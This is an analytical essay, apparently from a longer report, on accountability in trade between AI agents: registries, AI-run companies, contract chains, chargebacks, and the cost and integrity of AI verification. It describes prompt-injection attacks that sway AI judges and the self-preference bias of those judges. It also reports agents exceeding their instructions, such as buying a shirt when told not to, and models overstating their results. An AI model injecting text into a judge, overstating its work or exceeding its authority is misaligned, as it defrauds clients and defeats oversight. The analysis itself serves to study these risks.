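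The provider may also have changed since it earned its record. The owner of an *ERC-8004* identity can replace the model behind it or sell the identity to someone else, and the old feedback stays attached. Even an ordinary update can change a model's decisions. Two versions of Claude decided 11 of the 99 Lemon disputes differently. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an agent's identity tie together its operator, its model or software version, the tasks it may perform and the evidence of its past behaviour. A client could then give less weight to verdicts on an earlier version. But if every update erased the record, providers would lose the future trade that keeps them honest, and they might put off improvements to protect their records.

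## The view that a responsible person or company must stand behind the agent

Bonds and records are both meant to penalise software, which legally owns no property. If nobody is legally responsible for the agent, a client can collect at most what is held in escrow or in a bond. On this view, a verdict has to be enforceable against a person or company with assets.

Suppose the sorted files were evidence in a lawsuit, the labels were random, and the client's principal missed a deadline and lost $5,000. The escrow holds $10, and a provider that expects 20 more jobs has about $80 of profit to lose. The company that owns the provider may be able to pay the $5,000 without locking it up in advance. The company also chooses the provider's model and decides which jobs the provider may accept, so holding it liable puts the threat of paying on someone who can prevent the next failure.

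Human traders have long depended on legal identity. Hadfield and Koh explain that it developed as trade and cities grew and people began trading with people they didn't know. In ancient Athens, only registered citizens could own land or ask a court to enforce a contract. Even credit rating agencies need legally defined identities, which suggests that a shared record of verdicts would need them too.

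### Tying an agent to its owner

Hadfield and Koh see two ways to make an agent accountable. The law could require every agent that makes contracts to have a registered human or company that answers for everything the agent does. Or the law could treat the agent as a legal person, so that others could sue it in its own name and a court could seize its assets.

Holding the owner liable can be difficult because the law rarely holds people liable for what they could not foresee or control. A principal is also normally bound only by acts within the authority it gave its agent or appeared to give. If an owner tells its agent to earn as much as it can from sorting jobs, and the agent submits random labels because they cost less to produce, the owner may say that it never authorised fraud.

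*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) considers this defence weak because only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not exactly how it happens, and published incidents have already shown deployed agents exceeding their instructions. It also cites a 2024 case in which a British Columbia tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The paper's reasoning seems persuasive for a company whose software deals with the public, but less so for someone who rents an agent for an afternoon and cannot inspect it.

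Either way, the client must be able to find the owner. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) call this identity binding, which means authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. Website logins already do some of this, but they often lead only to a pseudonymous account, and nothing comparable exists when two agents deal directly with each other.

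The link can stay private if a trusted intermediary holds the owner's name and releases it when a client needs redress, much as internet providers share information about users in criminal investigations. An agent ID, a unique identifier for one running copy of an agent, could record this link and include certificates about the agent's tools or safeguards. It could also connect helper agents to the agent that created them.

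Certificates can be unreliable. Chan and colleagues describe TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than those it did not.

### Companies that AI systems run

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) combine Hadfield and Koh's two routes in *How to Count AIs*. They propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

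A public registry would list each A-corp, its owners and the public keys of the agents that manage it. It could also list limits, for example that an agent may commit the company to no more than $10,000 and only until a certain date. A client would check a provider's signature against the registry in a fraction of a second, and a deal outside the limits would fail.

Anything signed with a valid key counts as the company's act. An ordinary firm can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside their job, but an A-corp could not blame a rogue sub-agent, because the law would not recognise the sub-agent.

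A court could seize whatever the A-corp owns, including the money it needs for computing. The owners would normally lose no more than their stake. Courts could make them pay more if they had given the company too little capital, mixed its money with their own or used it to hide a fraud. Owners who ordered the wrongdoing would be personally liable.

The proposal avoids the question of whether 17 copies of a model are one agent or 17. The agent with the main key can give each copy a token that permits certain actions, such as spending up to $100. A copy without a token can't spend the company's money or make contracts for it. If the owner replaces the model, the company keeps its assets and debts, so a provider can't escape an unpaid judgment by switching models.

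Arbel and colleagues also expect the agents in charge to guard the keys, because a copy with different goals could waste the resources they need. They predict that badly run A-corps will go bankrupt, leaving those that pursue consistent goals. The infrastructure needed to test these predictions does not exist yet.

Arbel and colleagues expect many trading partners to ask that agents be registered, especially in large deals, but not enough to make registration general practice. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it and had no chance to ask. Agents can present false credentials, and buyers of illegal goods prefer sellers they can't identify. Ordinary businesses may not look closely either, because checking costs money and not knowing gives them an excuse. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require agents to register and businesses to check, possibly starting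 with risky fields such as finance and health care. A business that fails to check could share liability for harm the agent causes.

Limited liability can let an A-corp's owners profit from fraud. Suppose an A-corp takes 500 prepaid sorting jobs, fakes them all, and pays the proceeds out to its owners until only $1,000 is left. Faking saves $2,000, so the owners come out $1,000 ahead even if the clients seize everything that remains. To recover more, the clients would have to persuade a court to let them pursue the owners. Requiring a minimum level of capital would help, but it would bring back some of the cost of bonds. Arbel and colleagues are willing to consider unlimited liability if experience shows that owners need to bear more liability.

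### When the third agent in a chain fails

An agent that accepts a job may hire others to do parts of it, and the client may not know they exist. Sharma (2026), in *PACT*, an experimental Internet-Draft, specifies contracts that say in advance who pays when this goes wrong. Both parties sign a clause that sets the provider's bond, a cap on what the protocol can take from the provider, and a separate fund for checking the work. After an adverse verdict, the service holding the money pays it out in a fixed order:

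1. The client gets back any of the price still in escrow.
2. A successful challenger recovers its costs from the checking fund.
3. The bond compensates the client, up to an agreed limit.
4. The challenger receives a bounty from what remains of the bond.
5. Anything left goes by default to a destination that is neither party.

An earlier version of the draft left out the third step, so a defrauded client recovered nothing from the bond.

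Each subcontract includes a hash of the contract above it, and the service checks that the buyer in the subcontract is the seller in that contract. Without this check, someone could make a competitor lose its bond by creating a job designed to fail and attaching it to the competitor's contract.

Suppose client A pays B $180 to sort and translate an archive. B hires C to sort it for $60 and D to translate it for $60. B posts an $18 bond and C posts a $6 bond, each a tenth of the price. D does good work, but C labels the files at random.

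If a verifier catches this before anyone is paid, B recovers its $60 from escrow and can hire someone else to sort the files. If there is no time for a replacement, B's own delivery fails and A gets its $180 back. B still owes D $60 for the translation, which C's $6 bond would not cover. B cannot tell A to collect from C instead. Under Sharma's rule, recovery flows up the chain, but B's obligation to A stays in full. Without this rule, B could hire a shell company, let it fail, and offer A only the shell's tiny bond.

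Now suppose the verifier passes everything, the money goes out, and A discovers the random labels during the challenge period. If A's challenge against B and B's challenge against C both succeed, the agents end up as follows, before their own costs:

| Agent | Received | Paid or forfeited | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the client | $18 from B's bond | $180 | −$162 |
| B | $180 from A and $6 from C's bond | $120 to C and D, and its $18 bond | +$48 |
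| C | $60 from B | its $6 bond | +$54 |
| D | $60 from B | nothing | +$60 |

A has a useless archive and has lost $162, while C has made money from random labels. B may not even get the $6, because the draft requires that C's contract can close before A's challenge period ends, and C may already have its bond back when A complains.

Part of the problem is how the draft sets bonds. It requires a bond of at least P(1 − q)/q, where P is the price and q is the chance that the system catches and proves a failure in time. If a verifier checks every delivery, the draft sets q at one and requires no bond. But if the judge misses one sham delivery in five, q is 0.8, and the formula requires a $45 bond on a $180 job. If the judge also rejects one honest job in five, the honesty condition raises the bond to $120.

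Even with a $120 bond, A would be $60 short and would have to seek the rest from B's owner. PACT leaves that to ordinary law and to whatever system identifies the parties. Its signed contract would be useful evidence, but A would still need something like the A-corp registry to find out whom to sue. Sharma knows of no service or traders using the protocol.

### Card refunds and insurance

Card networks can move money after a dispute without a lawsuit, through a process called a chargeback. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains, the bank that issued the card generally refunds an unauthorised charge first. It can then pass the loss through the merchant's bank to the merchant, unless the merchant can show that the cardholder properly authorised the purchase. This works because each party already has a contract with the next, so nobody has to track down a stranger.

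Agents have begun to use this system. In July, Visa (2026) announced that agents were making live purchases for cardholders at participating European merchants. In April, Fortune (2026) had described adoption as relatively limited.

Proving authorisation is harder when an agent places the order. In an example from Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer has a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing connects the charge to that instruction. The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill introduced in July, would generally require agents to keep real-time records but would not expressly require records that link these companies' systems.

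Chargebacks also give buyers an opportunity to cheat. Under Regulation Z, a US rule on consumer credit, cardholders can dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) warns that a buyer who dislikes what the agent chose has a reason to claim one of these grounds. The merchant usually bears the loss, and can lose its payment processing if it has too many chargebacks. Large merchants can use contracts to pass this risk to the platform that runs the agent, but small ones are less likely to have the bargaining power.

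Card companies are starting to write rules for agents, and the rules place the cost on different people:

- American Express promises to protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by a registered agent's error, provided the agent sent it the customer's authenticated intent. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes this as a future benefit.
- Visa's rules have mentioned agent purchases since April and require identity checks for them, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons, which found no such language in Mastercard's public processing rules.
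- Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* reports that Visa's October rules make the cardholder responsible for what a registered agent provider does, without creating a special dispute procedure. Chargeflow sells chargeback services to merchants.

Chargeflow also finds no rule that makes the agent's platform liable. If that is right, the platform, which is best placed to correct the agent's mistakes, pays for them only when a large merchant has insisted on it.

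American Express's promise works much like insurance. Insurers could cover providers in the same way, paying clients when a verdict goes against the provider and setting premiums from the provider's record. Chan and colleagues suggest that logs of how often human overseers reject an agent's actions could help with pricing. If a sorting provider failed on 2% of its jobs and each failure cost the client $15, claims would average 30 cents per job, which a provider earning $4 per job could afford.

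But insurance compensates the client without necessarily deterring the provider. An insurer can make the provider pay part of each claim, but even paying the full $15 would fall short of the $23.50 needed to deter it when a verifier checks one job in five. The insurer would have to raise the provider's premiums or cancel its cover, which would deter only a provider that plans to stay in business.

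### Slow courts and small claims

One objection is that nobody will go to court over a sorting job. If a lawsuit costs $2,000 and succeeds 80% of the time, it makes sense only for losses above $2,500. Even if going to court were free, courts normally award what the client lost, which is $15 here and again too little to deter a provider that is usually not caught.

Defenders of this view can answer that platforms should settle small claims and leave large ones to the law. A platform that knows its members and handles their payments can refund $10 by a simple rule, or send the dispute to a private AI court. When it finds a sham job, it can recheck the provider's other jobs. If 300 of them are shams, the platform has a $3,000 claim against one identifiable company, which is worth taking to court.

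How well this works depends on where the agents meet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. One organisation may control all the agents, several may deploy agents under agreed rules, or agents may meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. An organisation can correct its own agents directly, so it has little need for verdicts that outsiders can check. Rules shared by several organisations can require each member to name an owner and accept the platform's decisions. On public infrastructure, where strangers most need such a requirement, no one can impose it.

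Blycha and colleagues want to make the law work faster. In their design, AULA, each agent has a registry entry that ties it to a legal person, along with legal terms that software can read and check whenever the agent acts. The terms can take account of the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment. For example, software could block a file-sorting agent from sending files abroad if the agent's terms forbid it. Blycha and colleagues argue that making owners strictly liable without such tools, or a way to insure the risk, would discourage people from using agents.

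Software can easily check a spending limit or a destination. It is much less clear whether software can check that work was "fit for purpose", because that requires judging quality, which is the original problem. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions.

### Borders, privacy and agents without owners

An A-corp registered in Delaware might trade with partners in Singapore, Germany and Brazil on the same day. Arbel and colleagues propose that countries recognise one another's A-corps, as they do ordinary companies, but concede that international coordination is slow. In the meantime, a client could deal only with providers registered where it can realistically sue, or ask others for a larger bond.

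Registration also exposes information. Sharma points out that a public log of contracts would reveal a company's suppliers and spending, and recommends against publishing records that name both parties without their consent. Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers. An intermediary that keeps names confidential would help, though it would be an attractive target for hackers.

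Arbel and colleagues seem to want both privacy and openness. They say an agent's credential need not reveal its principal to a trading partner, but they also want owners to disclose their stakes and publicly record any change of ownership. If anyone can search those records, a partner who knows the company's number can look up its owner.

Some agents will have no owner anyone can find, either because the owner is hiding or because the agent has copied itself somewhere. Arbel and colleagues expect such agents to struggle to buy computing power, since sellers would prefer customers they can sue. Sellers paid in advance may not care. A client can still hire such an agent safely if it assumes it will never recover more than the escrow and the bond. That may be enough for a $10 sorting job, but not for the one with a $5,000 deadline.

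## Whether checking can cost less than the trade is worth

No matter who backs an agent, a verdict requires someone to check its work, and the check has to cost less than the trade is worth. Defenders of proof and of AI judges expect checking to get cheaper, because computers do it and the price of computing keeps falling. But Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI lowers the cost of doing work much faster than the cost of checking it, so more and more of what agents produce will go unchecked.

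### Two cost curves

Their model gives every task two costs. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it is

wage × feedback time ÷ experience

The wage is what a human expert charges, and the feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether the work was good. That can be milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. Experience lets the expert judge sooner. The expert charges for the whole wait, not just the hours spent checking, because they are blamed if the work turns out to be bad.

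A firm automates a task if that costs less than a human's wage, and verifies it if the check fits the firm's budget. This gives four regimes, shown here with illustrative examples:

| | Check fits the budget | Check exceeds the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: code that must pass a set of tests | Runaway risk zone: advice on a ten-year strategy |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone: a roof repair that anyone can inspect | Pure tacit zone: mentoring a future chief executive |

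More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top, but not from right to left. Catalini and colleagues expect some tasks to move from left to right, because people learn to check work by doing that work themselves, and AI is taking over the junior jobs where they learned. In their model, halving the time people spend practising eventually halves their experience, which doubles the cost of every check at a given wage.

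Much of this follows from the definitions. The model's cost of verifying includes a wage but no computing, so cheaper computing can't reduce it. Once a program can do a check, such as running a unit test, the check counts as execution, and verification includes only what machines can't yet do. This is a reasonable way to describe the scarcity of human judgment, but it is little help in judging whether a client can have a $10 batch checked for less than the $9 of value the trade creates.

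### If AI checkers improve as fast as AI workers

When Catalini and colleagues allow for AI checkers, the cost of verifying a task becomes the lower of the human cost and ξ/K, where K is computing power and ξ is a constant. In the simplified version of their model, automating task i costs i/K. Doubling K therefore halves both the cost of automating a task and the cost of an AI check, so the ratio between them stays fixed. Once ξ/K falls below the budget, every task passes the verification test and the right-hand column of the table is empty. The widening cost gap disappears, and the shortage of human experts no longer limits checking.

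Other conclusions still hold. No amount of computing can show today whether a ten-year strategy will work. A firm that bears none of the harm from bad work won't buy even a one-cent check. Catalini and colleagues' main objection to AI checkers also still holds. A checker with the same blind spots as the worker will pass the worker's mistakes, so more work passes while its real quality falls, and firms become falsely confident. The model represents this with a penalty factor "much larger than one" but doesn't estimate it.

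Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested how well 18 models could judge whether long pieces of AI work met specific written criteria. With both kinds of error weighted equally, the best judge scored 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on coding, compared with 94.5% and 90.5% for human annotators. A score of 89.4% means that d − f is about 0.79. If payment for a $10 job depended on one such criterion and the judge checked every job, a penalty of only about $5.10 would be enough to deter a sham. The cost of checking therefore no longer depends on human time when the criteria are clear. The benchmark leaves out ambiguous criteria, so it doesn't cover disputes like the one over the amending letter.

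The three leading judges shared 16% of their errors on research and 21% on coding. This overlap is low, but if the judges had erred independently at the same error rates, they would have shared even fewer, at most about 9% and 15%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much such overlap matters. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

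p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, this rises to 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers it only to 8.2%, while halving one model's error rate and leaving the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 6.3%. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose slightly. A client should therefore prioritize a checker's accuracy over whether it comes from a different model family.

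Shared error seems much worse when the right answer isn't known until later. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, versus 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These models are old now, but the result suggests that false confidence is a larger danger for strategy advice than for work that a judge can check against written criteria.

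### The cheapest policy for three sizes of trade

The honesty condition shows how much checking a trade needs. Suppose trades of $0.30, $10 and $10,000 all have the sorting job's proportions, so that cheating saves 40% of the price and the trade creates value worth 90% of it. The checker catches 90% of shams and condemns 5% of honest work. The share of jobs to check is then

q = s ÷ ((d − f)L)

If the provider can lose only its payment, L equals the price and the price cancels out, so the 47% found earlier for the sorting job applies at every size of trade. A larger penalty reduces q in proportion, but the provider has to deposit the difference as a bond. If r is the cost of tying up one dollar for the length of a job, checks and deposits together cost least when

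L = √(cs ÷ ((d − f)r))

where c is the cost of one check. The table assumes that deposits last a week and that money costs 10% a year. A check costs $1 on the two smaller trades and $500, for an expert's time, on the largest.

| Trade | Value created | Payment at risk only | Cheapest policy with a bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | $0.27 | Check 47% of jobs, at $0.47 per job | Check 1.6%, with a bond of $8.28, at $0.03 per job |
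| $10 | $9 | Check 47% of jobs, at $0.47 per job | Check 9.5%, with a bond of about $40, at $0.17 per job |
| $10,000 | $9,000 | Check 47% of jobs, at $235 per job | Check 13%, with a bond of about $25,000, at $115 per job |

The 30-cent trade fails if the provider can lose only the payment, because checking costs more than the value the trade creates. Random audits can make it work only if the provider can lose more than the price. With a $1 check, the penalty has to exceed 52 cents for the trade to break even. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) found a similar trade-off in simulations where the penalty was the payment plus a margin, with the best policy auditing less as the margin grew.

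A bond is an awkward way to impose this penalty, because a provider doing 1,000 of these jobs a day would have to keep about $58,000 on deposit to earn $120 a day. A shared record could impose it instead, since losing only about 72 jobs would cost the provider $8.58 in profit.

The cheap AI judge considered earlier, which is right 80% of the time, could do the same. Each check costs one cent, and with no bond, only two-thirds of the 30-cent jobs need checking. But its wrong verdicts cost honest providers an average of four cents per job, a third of their profit. With the more accurate $1 check, they lose an average of 0.7 cents per job for every combination of q and L that just meets the condition.

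For $10,000 trades, the cheapest policy may not be the best, because it leaves 87% of jobs unchecked and deterrence doesn't prevent honest mistakes. Most clients would probably pay to have every job checked, which costs $500 per trade, less than 6% of the value created, and requires no bond.

Cheaper computing won't necessarily make small trades easier to check. If competition lowers the price of a job along with its cost, checks have to get cheaper just to keep up. With only the payment at risk, the limit of about $19 for a check on the sorting job is 3.2 times what honest work costs. How real checks compare depends on the task:

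- In coding, *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports that checking every step raises an agent's total cost to between 2.1 and 3.9 times that of working unchecked. The checking therefore adds 1.1 to 2.9 times the cost of the work, which is within the limit.
- In fact-checking, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, found that an AI agent's check of a misleading article cost 3 to 169 times as much as generating it. Most of that range is far over the limit, although an honest article would also cost more to produce than an invented one.
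- Full proofs of inference take dozens of times as long as running the model, so they are over the limit if the client is buying only computation at close to cost.

### Auditing a few claims

A client can also save money by checking only part of a job. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) studies an approach it calls bounded verification. The provider attaches a few claims that a program can check, and the client audits some of them at random. A provider that sorts files might claim that every file has exactly one label and that all 212 invoices are under "finance". The client generally turns down borderline proposals that contain nothing checkable.

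The experiment used two GPT-4.1 agents, a Trader that proposed deals and a Risk Manager that approved or rejected them. The Trader could attach four claims to each deal, covering its intent, two risk measures and its confidence. Each setting ran for 1,000 episodes. About half were ambiguous, meaning the deal obeyed the risk limits but came within 8% of them.

The Risk Manager approved over 96% of the ambiguous deals when claims were attached. Without claims, it approved about 9% when it audited nothing and none when it audited everything. At an audit rate of 30%, the two agents' combined payoff in these deals was 1.61 with claims and 0.13 without. Checking one random claim per audit worked about as well as checking all four. At most 1.2% of the approved deals in these tests broke the limits.

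This shows that checkable claims can keep good deals from being rejected, but not that audits deterred lying. The payoff was just as high, at 1.64, when nobody audited the claims. Also, much of the loss from silence came from a rule requiring the Risk Manager to reject unsupported borderline deals.

The paper's own honesty condition points the same way. Leaving aside the small cost of writing the claims, lying doesn't pay if

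(chance of detection) × (V + L) ≥ V

where V is the gain from getting a bad deal approved and L is the penalty. At a 30% audit rate, the chance of detection is at most 0.3. In the baseline, V was 1 and L was 2, so the left side was at most 0.9 and lying should have paid. In the "temptation" setting, V was 2 and L was 1, and the shortfall was larger. Yet bad approvals stayed below 0.5% in both. Something other than the penalty kept the Trader in line, perhaps its training or its prompt. The audits were also never wrong, which makes bounded verification look cheaper than it would be with real judges.

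### Who pays for checking

Firms may not pay for checks even when they can afford them. Catalini and colleagues point out that a firm that checks its agents creates tools, precedents and safety knowledge that others use for free, while it bears only part of the harm when its agents fail. If it bears a fifth of the harm, it will stop spending on checks while another dollar would still prevent almost $5 of harm. Buyers who can't tell checked work from unchecked work also won't pay extra for checked work, so cheaper unchecked work drives it out of the market. Catalini and colleagues want strict liability and mandatory insurance to make firms bear more of the harm. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that Catalini expects companies to profit by selling "liability as a service".

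Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, finds a similar problem between a single seller and buyer. The seller buys attestation until the next bit costs more than it adds to the seller's own profit, ignoring what the buyer saves. Suppose an attestation costs a sorting provider 10 cents per job, brings it 6 cents in extra sales, and saves the client 8 cents of inspection. The attestation is worth 14 cents to the two together, but the provider won't buy it because it would lose 4 cents. If the client contributed 5 cents, the provider would gain 1 cent and the client 3.

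A provider can also buy too much verification, even when all of it is accurate. Suppose the attestation costs 10 cents and shows that the provider has good evidence of how much the client values the work, which persuades the client to accept a higher price. Before that cost, the provider gains 12 cents and the client loses 9. The provider buys the attestation because 12 cents is more than it costs, although the two together gain only 3 cents from it.

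A trade can also fail despite accurate evidence if that evidence concerns the wrong fact. In Xie's model, each agent follows a rule about how to share the value of the trade but applies it to its own estimate of that value. Say the provider's agent promises to leave the client 40% of the value, and the client's agent insists on 40%. If the provider's agent thinks the sorted files are worth $20 to the client, it asks for $12. If the client's agent thinks they are worth $15, it will pay at most $9. Even if the provider proves that its agent followed the rule, the trade will fail because the agents disagree about what the files are worth to the client.

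Xie also shows that evidence is worth buying only if it could change the client's decision. A client that doubts whether the labels are right gains little from a proof of which model produced them. Evidence that addresses the client's doubt can pay for itself. In one of Xie's numerical examples, a seller raises its payoff from 0.85 to 1.10 by proving that it kept to a restrained pricing rule, because the buyer no longer needs such a strict limit on what it will pay. Xie's results come from theory and calculation and have not yet been tested against market data.

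### A measurement that would settle it

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) comes close to the right measurement for software. Its "Verification Tax" is the cost of tests, reviews, security checks and rework divided by the cost of generating the code. The ratio can be low because someone skipped the tests, so the paper recommends reducing the cost of checking while holding reliability fixed.

The same approach would work for agent trade. For each type of task, researchers could find the cheapest way to reach a given value of d − f, say 0.85, and divide its cost by the cost of honest work. They would need to repeat this with each generation of models. If the ratio fell or held steady for sorting, coding and market reports, the defenders of AI judges would be right about those tasks, whereas Catalini and colleagues would be right if it kept rising.

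*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a checker must be tested on the worker's own errors, because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to detect. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) recommends remeasuring the checker's error rates whenever the worker model changes. The tests should also include providers that try to fool the checker. According to *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), only formal domains such as proofs and program execution have verifiers that are sound, cheap and able to withstand such attempts.

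Someone also has to know the right answers, which is expensive for market reports and impossible for recent forecasts. As a partial substitute, Gorbett and colleagues ask two checkers about a claim and its opposite. If both checkers accept both statements, they must share an error. This gives a minimum rate of shared error without requiring the right answers, but it misses every case in which both checkers accept the false statement and reject the true one.

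## Whether verdicts can be protected from fabrication

The costs so far assume that a checker catches a fixed share of shams, however hard the provider tries to fool it. If the verifier checks one sorting job in five, catches 90% of shams and condemns 5% of honest work, the provider needs about $23.50 to lose. Suppose the provider finds a trick that gets half of the detected shams through. Then d drops to 0.45, and the honesty condition requires

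L ≥ $4 ÷ (0.2 × (0.45 − 0.05)) = $50

The penalty more than doubles because false alarms have not fallen along with detections. If a trick defeats a share a of detections, no penalty is large enough once the remaining detection rate, d(1 − a), falls to the false-alarm rate, f. To reach that point, a trick must work 94% of the time against this checker, but only 75% of the time against the cheap AI judge that rejects 80% of shams and 20% of honest work.

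A cheat can forge the evidence, influence or take control of the verifier, fill the record with false entries, or stage the trades that the record describes.

### Evidence that the provider writes

AI agents sometimes overstate their work even when nobody is paying for a favourable verdict. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that two models overstated their results after failing to match a recent human training method. Evidence floors and settlement factorization keep a provider's own account of its work from deciding its pay, but somebody else must then be paid to supply the evidence.

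Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, propose a way to pay outsiders. Traders bet on a question, as in a prediction market, and can also submit evidence. If nothing outside the market will ever settle the question, the submitted evidence is used to settle it. For the sorting job, the question could be whether the batch is good, and each piece of evidence could be one document with its correct label. Once an agreed number of pieces has arrived, the market calculates the share θ of them that supports each answer. It then draws an answer at random, with probability proportional to exp(θ/τ), where the market's creator chooses τ.

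Suppose 90% of the evidence supports "good" and 10% supports "bad". The market almost always returns "good" when τ is 0.1, but returns "bad" 17% of the time when τ is 0.5. A larger τ reduces what a trader can gain by withholding unfavorable evidence, because each piece affects the verdict less, but it also makes the verdict more random.

Hossain and colleagues prove that traders can gain at most a small amount by withholding evidence or misstating their beliefs. The proof does not cover traders who invent evidence, so the proposal relies on an AI judge to check submissions and on traders who stake money to dispute its decisions. The market is therefore no more resistant to fabrication than that judge. The operator also has to subsidise the trading, although its loss has a known limit. This system is too elaborate for a $10 job, but it could suit a client choosing a provider for thousands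 of jobs, which resembles the paper's main example of finding the best model for a task.

### Text that sways an AI judge

An AI judge has to read what the provider delivers, so the provider can include text meant to sway the verdict. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes instruction attacks, which contain a direct command such as an order to pass the work, from content attacks, which shift the verdict through misleading context. Filters can recognise commands by their wording, but catching a content attack requires comparing the verdicts of several models. Attacks on one open model also worked on another between 50.5% and 62.6% of the time, so a provider can test attacks on a free model before submitting work to the real judge.

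*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys this research and describes a test of 15 attacks and seven defences on 12 models. The judges were vulnerable in many kinds of task, but much more in translation than in mathematics. Alibaba's commercial judge resisted the usual attacks, but its average scores rose from about 1.5 to over 6 when the testers added a long, irrelevant ending to text they had tuned against it.

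If hidden text makes the cheap judge that checks every batch accept half of the bad batches it would otherwise have rejected, d falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The smallest sufficient penalty then rises from $6.67 to $20, which is more than the $10 in escrow. For sorting, the client can easily prevent this by accepting only labels from a fixed list, which leaves the provider no place for text meant to sway the judge. A client that orders a market report can't do this, because the text is the product.

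### Judges that prefer their own work

A provider may get a lenient verdict without trying if it uses the same model as the judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how AI judges ranked their own medical answers with how outside judges ranked them, and found that every judge placed its own answer higher. The bias was about 8% smaller when the models' names were visible, so hiding the names did not help. Judges also favoured answers from their own model family by about the same amount. Written rubrics do not seem to solve the problem either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the preference persisted when judges used them, and that it grew with the length of the work on health and coding tests.

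The size of the effect is disputed. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that a simple gap in scores can mix bias with real differences in quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) suggests that a judge can also look biased when it is merely unsure. It reproduced four well-known studies and compared their results with judgments in which the judge's own answer did not appear. Uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the experimental results lost statistical significance.

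The medical study holds the answer fixed, so better work by the judge can't explain its result, but uncertainty might explain part of it. Injected text looks like the larger danger, because a provider can keep improving it. A marketplace can reduce self-preference fairly easily by choosing a judge from a different model family than the provider's. But it would need to know which model the provider used, and the provider could lie about that to get a judge biased in its favor.

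### Captured votes

UMA, one of the three services that Internet Court relies on for disputes, lets its token holders vote on the answer. It also settles bets on the prediction market Polymarket. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes UMA's version of the challenge game, in which a bonded answer stands unless someone disputes it within a set period, between two hours and two days. People dispute about 1.5% of proposed answers, and token holders settle those disputes by secret vote within 48 to 96 hours. Voters who chose the losing answer forfeit part of their tokens.

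That penalty encourages people to vote with the majority, which usually means voting truthfully when the truth is obvious. *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* explains that if large holders visibly back a wrong answer early, other voters may follow them to avoid the penalty. The survey's example is a Polymarket question on whether Ukraine would agree to President Trump's mineral deal before April. When the survey appeared in 2025, five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to decide any question. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) warns that low turnout can also leave the outcome to a few holders.

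A group that already controls a token vote can sell one more verdict at little extra cost, because the same wallets can vote on every dispute. This puts even a $10 dispute at risk, although nobody would buy 65% of a token just to win it. The penalty for wrong votes does not deter the group, since the majority decides which votes were wrong.

Courts such as Kleros draw jurors at random instead, so a provider doesn't know in advance whom to bribe, and someone with few tokens rarely gets control. If a court draws five jurors in proportion to their tokens, someone with 10% of the tokens has a majority on fewer than one panel in 100. But random draws can make concentrated ownership more dangerous. A group with 45.6% of the tokens has a majority on 42% of panels, even though it would fall short of UMA's 65% threshold in a full vote.

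Human jurors are too expensive for a $10 job, but drawing an AI judge at random from several models costs almost nothing extra. This prevents the provider from tuning its text to one judge, but it may not need to, because an attack that works on one model also works on another more than half the time.

### Ratings that cost less than a cent

The best evidence on the record itself comes from Xiong and colleagues, who collected every registration and rating under ERC-8004 on three blockchains from launch to 13 May 2026. They looked for Sybil identities, which are accounts run by one actor but presented as independent parties. They traced each reviewer to the account that first funded it, then to that account's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose trails led to the same origin, including trails on different blockchains.

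| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
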